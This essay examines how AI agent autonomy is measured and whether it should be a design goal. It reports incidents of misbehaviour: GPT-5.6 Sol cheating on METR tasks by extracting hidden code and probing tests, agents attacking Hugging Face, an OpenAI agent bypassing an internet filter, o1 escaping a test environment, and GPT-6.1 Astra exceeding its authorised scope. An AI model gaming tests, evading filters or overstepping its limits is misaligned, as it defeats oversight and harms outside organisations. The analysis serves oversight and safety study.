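A time horizon is based on how long a person would need for a task, but people often mistake it for the time an agent spends working. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against this mistake. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs the difference when it reports METR's finding for Claude Mythos Preview, writing that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours. A person would need that long, but the model might finish much sooner, as OpenAI's model did with the cycle double cover conjecture. A person can also lengthen a run by telling the model not to give up early.

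### What people supply before the clock starts

Nobody helps the agent during a METR run, but people do a great deal beforehand:

- **The task.** Somebody decides what needs doing and writes instructions that another person could follow.
- **The environment.** Somebody provides a working computer with the necessary files and tools, and a harness.
- **The scoring rule.** Somebody decides what counts as finished and writes the tests.
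- **The human times.** Somebody chooses whom to time. If those people take twice as long as the company's regular staff because they don't know the code, every task length doubles, and so does the horizon, though the model hasn't changed.

None of these is an intervention, and people who do the tasks receive most of the same help, so it is fair to credit the model and harness with the result. But a clear task with a definite test leaves out much of what makes office work difficult, such as finding out what the client wants, so a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that an agent can do a colleague's work for an afternoon.

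### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

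The same runs produced three estimates:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the assessor discards those attempts. Because there are few results for long tasks, the choice of scoring rule can move the fitted curve substantially.

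Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a weakness. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill, finding holes in the test. Discarding it makes Sol look better than it is if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise do. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

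The first rule makes sense for an employer, who wants the job done as she asked. The highest figure is also relevant to someone worried about what a model could do if it ignored its instructions. A better way to find out what Sol can do without exploiting loopholes would be to close them and run those tasks again, as an assessor would rerun a task without a hint.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't significantly beyond other leading models in software and research. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the people who write them may influence the horizon too.

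### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR has since broadened its tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The tasks included a set of conceptual arguments and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also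 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tasks are closer to real research, but their scores depend more on people. METR has estimated how long the longest tasks would take a person, and its staff, who may have high or unusual standards, decided which evaluations were useful. Still, strict marking is unlikely to fully explain a result of zero, which is also consistent with what happened when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions.

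### How often people step in

Companies that sell agents can count how often people help those agents in real use. Anthropic's study of autonomy measured the length of turns in Claude Code, its programming agent. A turn ends when the agent finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

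Turn length increased steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, so the longer turns reflect changes in people as well as in the machine. A faster model also scores lower on turn length for doing the same job.

Counting interventions avoids that problem. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests that the agent needed less help, rather than that people had stopped paying attention. Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, so the size of the improvement is less certain.

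A simple count also treats very different interventions alike. About 32 per cent of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample supplied missing technical context or corrections, which are contributions to the work. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Of the times Claude stopped by itself, 12 per cent were to ask for passwords or other access. A password is usually only an enabling condition. A click on "approve" could be either a contribution or an enabling condition, depending on whether the user read what she was approving.

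People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. With experienced users, the agent therefore looks more autonomous when measured by approvals but less so when measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every action, which seems plausible, though they may also attempt harder tasks.

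Another approach is to ask who made the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

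This is more informative than a count of interventions, but the percentages still weight every decision equally. One planning decision can settle hundreds of later ones, as Sumner's rule against workarounds did when his agents translated Bun.

A user's knowledge also affects how much an agent does after each prompt. Claude took about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts, but much of this gap seems to come from differences in the tasks they gave it. After adjusting for the kind of task, its value and several other factors, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated with only 9 per cent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, the increase is about 41 per cent.

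### Horizons from everyday use

Anthropic has also calculated time horizons from everyday use. Its Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million exchanges from its API, which customers' programs use to send requests to the model. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

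| Source | 50% horizon | Who chose the tasks | Help after the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours | METR | None |
| API exchanges | 3.5 hours | Customers | None within the exchange |
| Claude.ai conversations | about 19 hours | Users | Corrections and further requests |

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the 19-hour figure tacitly measures a person and a machine together, because the user chooses suitable tasks, corrects the output and solves parts of the problem. The figure is also an extrapolation, since Anthropic extended a fitted line to the point where the success rate would fall to half. It therefore doesn't mean that Claude could do more than two days' work unaided.

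Even a little help can raise a system's horizon. In the earlier example, suppose a user runs the model with the 320-minute horizon twice on each task and can always recognise a good result. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed half the time on tasks of nearly 15 hours.

Suppose she divides a 640-minute task into four equal parts. The model has a 35 per cent chance of completing the whole task and about a 65 per cent chance of completing each part. If the parts are independent and nobody checks them, the chance that all four go right is only 17 per cent, so dividing the task makes success less likely. But if she notices every failure and has the model try that part once more, the chance rises to nearly 60 per cent, so her main contribution in this example is spotting failures.

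People also tend to avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, which makes it look more capable than it would on a random sample of tasks. When a better model appears, they may give it harder tasks, so its success rate may not rise. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Horizons measured in everyday use help estimate what people achieve with Claude, but they can't replace a test with fixed tasks.

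The Economic Index also distinguishes automation from autonomy. A user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the entire task, so it is highly automated. But Claude has few decisions to make, so Anthropic rates its autonomy as low. The thermostat is a more extreme example of high automation with low autonomy.

### Automation inside the laboratories

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found that none of the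 work it measured was at AL5, where a system would find the problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use.

Even in the 26 per cent, a person supplied the prompt and supervised. The figure measures a share of the work, not of the ideas behind it. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. If an engineer spent an hour discussing the approach with a colleague before writing the prompt, that conversation might not appear in those records.

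In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. An assessor who recorded only that these agents had "human oversight" would miss how rarely people took part in the monitoring.

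METR spent from August to October examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But staff said that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. This gives some outside support to Anthropic's claim that none of its work has reached AL5, but the support is limited because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

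OpenAI reports success rates instead. In September, according to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives newer figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | Latest figure |
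|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The article describes the agents as completing these tasks independently. If OpenAI still counts a task as a success when somebody stepped in, and if September's proportion still holds, agents complete fewer than 18 per cent of the longer tasks without help. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by reporting aided and unaided successes separately.

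Even if all these successes were unaided, they would imply a much shorter horizon than the one METR's benchmark gives. If the typical lengths in the two groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve like METR's would cross 50 per cent success at a little over two hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The comparison is rough because it sets only two groups against METR's full suite.

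In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses workplace data like these to argue that forecasts based on METR's benchmark greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He points out that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. He also finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

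Naam is right that an employer shouldn't expect agents to do as well in her office as they do on benchmarks. His argument about growth is weaker, because OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff now assign messier tasks of the same length, the success rate will understate the models' progress.

A single horizon also does not show how much success varies between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Running time is even less informative. The agents' daily work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, largely because researchers now run more agents at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at the same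 time.

Researchers at OpenAI still attribute most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra to people. Those who work on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed parts of the design jointly with Codex, and one credited Codex with important ideas. Another thought he was still better than Codex at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all sure this would last.

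## Deciding whether autonomy should be a design goal

Even if a designer knows how long her agent can work without help, she still has to decide how much to let it do. Suppose she is building one for a battery laboratory. It could suggest experiments for the chemists to run. It could run the laboratory's robots itself until it found a material that stored enough energy. Or it could decide whether batteries were worth working on, and switch to solar panels if it rated them as more important.

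A system has autonomy of execution if it can finish an assigned task without help, and autonomy of goals if it chooses what to pursue. The version that runs the robots has only autonomy of execution, while the one that might switch from batteries to solar panels also has autonomy of goals. People who argue about "autonomous AI" often don't say which kind of autonomy they mean, so they may be objecting to different kinds of system.

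Long tasks blur the distinction because a system has to set itself intermediate goals, such as getting a purer sample. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test that people had set, but the harm came from intermediate goals they chose themselves. A designer who sets only the ultimate goal therefore doesn't control everything that matters.

### Learning by acting

Some researchers treat autonomy as part of general intelligence. *The Future of AI Research* (2022), by Kristinn Thórisson and Henry Minsky, describes the field's founding aim as creating "autonomous self-contained systems" to rival people. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of AI, interviewed Thórisson in *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014). He says he wants a system that can manage mostly without its designers after it leaves the laboratory. The system would take over jobs its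 designers now do, such as identifying worthwhile tasks, working out what information each one requires and training for it.

The system would also generate its own sub-goals, but programmers would give it its top-level goals, which Thórisson calls drives. So he argues mainly for autonomy in pursuing goals, and he compares future superhuman software to an "autonomous hammer". His group's prototype, AERA, learned to conduct spoken interviews by watching people take part in one.

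Laurent Orseau, one of the researchers Kruel interviewed, explained why learning might require the freedom to act. The safest AI he could think of would answer questions but not be allowed to ask any, since asking is an action. He said it couldn't learn autonomously and might not become as clever as people would like in a reasonable time. A student who could read every chemistry book but never ask a question or do an experiment would have the same difficulty whenever an answer wasn't in the books.

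*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) makes a broader case for autonomy. Engineers now collect data, train a model, release it and later train it again. A system that learned from raw experience could skip that process, explore new tasks out of curiosity and cope with places its makers didn't understand well. The paper suggests uses from home robots to scientific discovery.

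These researchers are probably right that some knowledge comes only from acting. But the system that learns doesn't have to be the one that acts. A chemist can carry out the experiment a model proposes and type in the result, which is slower but just as informative. A model can also act in a closed setting. If it tries thousands of proofs in Lean and learns from the ones that fail, the worst likely outcome is wasted computing time.

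*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) replies to Liu and colleagues, who argued in 2023 for making AI fully autonomous. It objects that their proposal builds on existing machine learning and would therefore share its faults. A system that keeps learning after its release is also harder to assess, because testers can examine only the current version. A home robot could pick up a dangerous habit after they approve it.

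Thórisson thinks autonomy can make a system more predictable. He says ordinary software breaks in situations its programmers didn't foresee because it can't examine how it reaches its goals. AERA is meant to inspect and correct itself, and people can look inside it because it runs on explicit logic. He adds that a man can be fairly sure his grandmother won't rob a bank, because he knows her history and what people are like.

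Thórisson's interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, doubted that this answered the critics. He suggested that they had reasons to fear a superintelligent machine even if it wasn't deranged. Thórisson said his points undercut those reasons too, but he didn't explain how. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on neural networks, which Thórisson considers largely impenetrable, so the incident doesn't test his claim. For the same reason, a designer who uses neural networks can't rely on his assurance.

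### Problem solvers and artificial persons

Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist, told Kruel that a machine could be vastly intelligent without being an agent. For example, it could be an ordinary computer that solves scientific problems on demand. He quoted Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, who wanted a machine to find cures for cancer and wouldn't mind if it couldn't pass for a rock star. In the discussion that followed, Ozkural asked why anyone would want a bartender that could solve problems in general relativity while cleaning glasses.

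Most of this is an argument against autonomy of goals. Ozkural saw no need for "artificial persons", but he was willing to build semi-autonomous agents for special tasks if people could test whether the agents complied with laws and customs.

His best example of danger is an agent built to learn as much as possible about the world, which he thought might take over the solar system to get more computing power. The designer, not the agent, chose this goal. The agent is dangerous because its task has no end and no limit on resources. The example is therefore a reason to set bounded tasks, even for a machine that nobody would call a person.

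Paul Cohen, who had spent his career in AI, told Kruel there was little reason to think people wanted "complete, autonomous scientists". He expected decades of assistants, amplifiers and tools for parts of the scientific process. When he last looked at autonomous systems, he found showy demonstrations that contained little of interest. He was more impressed by projects that combined people and machines, such as Foldit, a game in which players work out the shapes of proteins.

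That description no longer fits a system like Bolzano, which solved about 200 open problems without guidance on any of them. But Cohen also predicted that machines would do much of the creative work in some sciences, so Bolzano's results don't refute his preference. He wanted people to keep control and make the ethical decisions, and people may still want that even when the machine is a good mathematician.

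Ozkural's problem solver works best when the answer is a piece of text, such as a proof. Curing cancer also requires someone to order the chemicals, run the trials and react when a patient gets worse. If the machine is used only for advice, people have to do all of that, so the case for more autonomy depends largely on how burdensome their involvement is.

### Tools that only advise

In a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known defence of machines that advise. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

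Karnofsky called this a tool and contrasted it with an agent:

1. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have.
2. The tool then shows a person the action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out.

He thought a general AI could work as a tool, and that people should expect it to. Such a machine would have no overall aim of its own and so no reason to trick anyone. He objected to autonomy of execution, in which an agent carries out its own plans, even if the user chooses its aim.

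In today's terms, the harness supplies the agent's second step. A chatbot that recommends a flight becomes an agent when somebody connects it to a booking site. This supports Karnofsky's view that the steps can be separated, but it also shows how easily people can join them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made this point to him in 2011, and Karnofsky agreed that a simple loop would probably be enough to join them.

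*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* treats Karnofsky's expectation as a forecast people can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had replied that a tool AI would be hard to build and wasn't obviously how people should or would develop general AI. Later developments partly support both of them. The first general-purpose language models the public used mostly answered questions, but within a few years companies were competing to sell agents.

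*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives users' demand for agents as an economic reason for that change. It also argues that makers can't keep a model docile just by wanting to, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's model o1, which got out of a test environment to repair a broken test. This is a fair objection to relying on a model's temperament, but a weaker one to Karnofsky's design, because o1 had been given the means to act.

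Advice can be dangerous too. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for almost any goal will use the most capable resource a person has, which is the AI. If a shopkeeper asks for the best way to double her sales, the answer may be to let the machine run the shop. She can refuse, or exclude the machine from the plan in advance, but her plan may then be less effective, and a competitor might choose to let the machine run his shop.

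Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had once thought the distinction might explain why AI experts seemed unworried about the risks. He changed his view after getting to know the field better.

### Services with an end

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) offers designers another way to avoid building one all-purpose agent. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded job and then stops. One might translate documents, another design circuits and another develop new services. Together they could cover everything people want done. Drexler objects that researchers had imagined advanced AI as a single rational mind, a picture they borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers.

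Drexler would let each service carry out its job with a good deal of autonomy, but he sees no need for any of them to have broad goals. For the battery laboratory, he might recommend separate systems to predict a material's properties, plan a test and look for safety problems. Keeping the project going indefinitely wouldn't serve the planning system's goal.

However, somebody has to connect the services. The chemists can do it at first, but they will be tempted to hand the job to another system, which will then have a much broader task. In the Hugging Face incident, each agent had its own narrow task, but many still joined the attack once they found a way to communicate. This suggests that Drexler's design also depends on real barriers between services.

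### The cost of waiting for people

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools which only advise will lose out to tools which act. Part of the case is about speed. When engineers speed up one part of a process, the slow parts take up more and more of the time that remains. If people account for a fraction h of the original time, and the machine's part becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

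1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. However fast the machine gets, the whole process can't become more than 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is share trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to write a change to a program, and an engineer takes 10 minutes to review it. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the whole job takes 15 minutes instead of 60, so it is only four times as fast. The engineer's review now takes up two thirds of the time, which gives her employer a reason to want less review.

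Gwern thinks competition will push systems toward autonomy. People would rather be driven to their destination than get directions and drive themselves. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and Gwern sees signs that operational pressure was leading those people to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. Gwern thinks law and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but that competitive pressure will remain.

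Peter Gács, another of Kruel's interviewees, illustrated this pressure with a parable. At the start of a nuclear war, the American and Soviet computers each advise their own government to drop the first bomb on its own headquarters. The Americans reject the advice as senseless, but the Soviets follow it and win because it was right. Gács thought people were already handing decisions to machines day by day because it gave them an advantage. His story assumes that the computer is right, and a government that followed faulty advice would have bombed its own headquarters for no benefit.

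The argument about speed is correct for jobs in which a person must approve every step quickly. It matters much less in a laboratory where each battery needs months of charging, because ten minutes of a chemist's time at the start adds almost nothing. People can also set limits in advance or inspect a sample of decisions later without making the machine wait.

Competition is a better guide to what companies will build than to what they should build. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost it more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. Gwern argues that a trading firm couldn't involve many people in its trading decisions and stay profitable, so it isn't surprising that they failed to stop the losses in time. That is a good reason not to depend on people to spot such a fault, and an equally good reason to have an automatic limit on losses, which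 would have slowed the firm very little.

### Whether acting makes a machine cleverer

Gwern also argues that an agent will be at least as intelligent as any tool, because an agent can always choose to only give advice. It can therefore do as well as a tool, and better where taking action helps.

This is true of the best possible agent. The agent a company actually trains may not hold back when it should, and Gwern concedes that it needs enough data to learn this. The proof also leaves out any downsides that the score doesn't include. An agent that finds a battery material sooner by running unsafe experiments scores higher if the designer counts only the time.

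Gwern gives examples of how choosing helps. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after treating a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. A program that chooses which examples to train on next can learn from fewer of them. In a neural network, a technique called attention directs more of the computation to the important parts of an input, such as the ambiguous part of a photograph.

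The different choices a computer system can make need very different permissions. Deciding which word in a sentence to concentrate on gives a model no more power over the world than treating every word alike, but deciding which patient gets which drug gives it a great deal. Gwern sees many layers between an algorithm and its surroundings, with no hard boundary, and expects a system to do more as it controls more of them. A designer can accept that and still build a system whose control stops at a particular layer, as that of Orseau's question-answering system would.

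Language models have also made the gap between tools and agents look smaller. Their makers first train them to predict text, which involves no action in the world, and much of their ability seems to come from this stage. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate an agent after only this training. So a company can get a capable model without letting it act, but the model may be easy to turn into an agent.

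### Ruling out full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without staying inside limits that people have set. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that nobody should build systems at the highest one.

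This rule limits autonomy of execution. Agents may still write and run code, as many already do, but only inside a fixed boundary. The rule is less restrictive than the title suggests, but it depends on the boundary containing the agents, and the agents that attacked Mitchell's company a year later were supposed to be inside one.

Mitchell and colleagues cite, as a warning, a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Officers compared the report with other warning systems and found that it was wrong. The example supports human judgement, but under favourable conditions, because the officers had independent evidence and a few minutes to use it. An officer who could see only the computer's report could have contributed much less.

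In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues ask whether designers could get the benefits of advanced AI without building agents. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't pursue aims in it. One part of the system generates theories that fit the evidence and assigns each a probability, and another uses all of those theories to answer questions.

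Suppose someone asks whether a new battery material will catch fire. The system has three theories of how the material behaves:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of fire if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Stable at all normal temperatures | 90% | 0% |
| Unstable when damp | 9% | 10% |
| Unstable when warm | 1% | 90% |

The overall chance of fire is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 1.8 per cent, but a system that used only its most probable theory would report a chance of zero.

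Bengio and colleagues would also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will do serious harm, and block the action if that chance exceeds a limit people have set. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would stop the fire test described here. This is a good answer to the complaint that people are too slow, because the check runs at machine speed.

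A Scientist AI is a less complete answer to Orseau, because it could suggest the most informative experiment but someone else would have to do it. The guardrail also has to detect harm that its makers may not have described well, and an agent may propose thousands of actions, each just under the risk limit. If each action has a 0.9 per cent chance of causing an accident, 100 independent actions have about a 60 per cent chance of causing at least one. A designer who uses such a guardrail should therefore limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action.

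### High automation with high control

Most of these proposals assume that people lose control as machines gain autonomy. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects this assumption in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He thinks single scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels misled designers by putting full human control at one end and full automation at the other. He rates human control and automation on separate scales, so a machine can be high on both.

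A digital camera is his clearest example. It sets the focus and exposure automatically, and the photographer decides what to photograph and when. She has more control over the picture than someone who misses the shot while adjusting the settings by hand.

The camera is an easy case because the photographer can see the picture at once and take another. But larger projects can work in a similar way. When Sumner's agents translated Bun, he couldn't have approved each change, but his rules applied to all of them. High automation and high control were compatible there because he could watch the results and a large set of tests already existed.

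Shneiderman's claim doesn't extend so easily to autonomy of goals. A photographer isn't in control of a camera that would rather photograph something else.

### What a person's approval is worth

Psychologists have long had reasons to doubt that adding a human in the loop puts that person in control, though many designers assume it does. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of one's own checks. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it didn't point out, and did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even when reliable instruments showed otherwise.

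A reliable machine makes this worse. If an agent's last 500 payments were all correct, a clerk will find it hard to read the next one carefully. And if approving payments is seldom a mistake, nobody will notice that she has stopped reading them.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe, much as polluters use green labels. They distinguish an information loop from a control loop. A manager who is "in the loop" about a project gets the emails but isn't expected to act. An engineer who steers an undersea robot receives signals from its sensors and sends instructions back. People often use the phrase when the human is only kept informed, and let readers assume that the human has control.

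The label can have legal effects too. Wilson and colleagues point out that some European data-protection rights apply only when a decision is based "solely on automated processing". A lender that has an employee click "approve" on every automated refusal might therefore claim that those rights don't apply. Wilson and colleagues also cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms. He found no evidence that policies requiring human oversight improve decisions, and he thinks such policies let agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid the blame.

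*Humanwashing* is a position paper without new data, and some of its argument goes too far. It relies on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI were less accurate on average than the better of the two alone. But a person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, which those experiments weren't designed to measure. The paper's claim that decision systems contain no real loop also fits a credit-scoring program better than an agent, which acts and then receives the results and possibly new instructions.

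But its practical advice is sound. Anyone who hears that a system has a human in the loop should ask what effect that person has and what evidence there is of that effect.

The share of an agent's proposals that a clerk rejects isn't enough to show how much control she exercises. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments and 10 of them are wrong. A careful clerk rejects 6 of the 10, along with 5 per cent of the correct payments, for a total of about 56. A careless clerk who rejected 56 payments at random would have the same rejection rate but little control, because on average she would stop fewer than one of the wrong payments.

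A better test is to plant mistakes and count how many the clerk catches. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays their security staff examine. A designer can also ask whether the clerk has time to look, whether she has evidence that didn't come from the agent, and whether her refusal stops the payment.

Time for reviewing changes is getting scarcer in software. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. Pull requests per developer had risen to 2.09 times their baseline, according to He and colleagues (July 2026), and review became the constraint as a result. If developers spent the same time reviewing as before, each change would get slightly less than half as much attention. A company could then still require a person to approve every change, but the approval would mean much less.

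This partly supports Gwern, since it shows people becoming the slow step. But instead of removing the reviewers, a company can limit how many changes its agents propose, or let a program check the routine ones and have people review those that could do real damage. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably add that the company should test the reviewers and agents together before deciding.

### What developers did in 2026

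After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

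On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents probed US government websites during the summer.

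The wording of that pause is close to Karnofsky's distinction. OpenAI restricted the use of tools, which let a model act, but the restriction as worded didn't cover a model that only answered questions. The company was able to separate answering from acting, at least in an emergency.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. For an agent that people will leave unattended, staying within the task is part of doing it properly. Someone who hires a builder to repair the roof doesn't want him to knock down a wall as well, however skilfully he does it.

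The decision is limited evidence against the idea that competition always forces companies to release more autonomous systems, because OpenAI made it voluntarily and could reverse it. The 2026 pauses also did not end the move towards autonomy. By mid-October, most of OpenAI's researchers were running several agents at once, and the company went on to develop a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Matching autonomy to the task

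None of these arguments supports the same degree of autonomy for every job. Gwern's is most convincing where people are too slow to help, Karnofsky's where they have time to consider the machine's advice, and Mitchell and colleagues' where a mistake can't be undone. Almost any designer can let a machine work alone if a program can check its answers and a wrong answer does no harm.

Autonomy of goals has much less support. Even Thórisson would have programmers supply the drives, and a machine can be intelligent without motives of its own, as Uther told Kruel. A designer might still want a machine to suggest what to pursue, since it may notice a promising question that people have missed. She can ask for suggestions without letting it act on them.

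A designer can start by asking whether people can undo a mistake, how quickly the system has to act and how easily someone can check the result:

| Task | Can people undo a mistake? | Speed required | Ease of checking | What the arguments for autonomy support | What the arguments against it support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | None in particular | Easy in Lean, once a person has checked the statement | Working unaided to the end | The same, in a closed environment |
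| Changing a program | Usually, before release | Hours | Partly, with tests | Writing, testing and releasing changes unaided | Writing and testing unaided, with a person reviewing risky changes |
| Running battery experiments | Mostly, apart from accidents | Hours to months | Moderate, by repeating them | Choosing and running experiments | Running them within safety limits, with a person approving new materials |
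| Paying suppliers | Sometimes | Days | Easy for one payment, tiring for thousands | Paying unaided | Preparing payments, with a person approving large or unusual ones |
| Trading shares at high speed | No | Milliseconds | Only afterwards | Trading unaided | Trading within fixed limits, with an automatic cut-off |
| Treating a patient | Often not | Minutes to weeks | Hard | Acting alone where delay would be more dangerous | Advising a doctor who has examined the patient |
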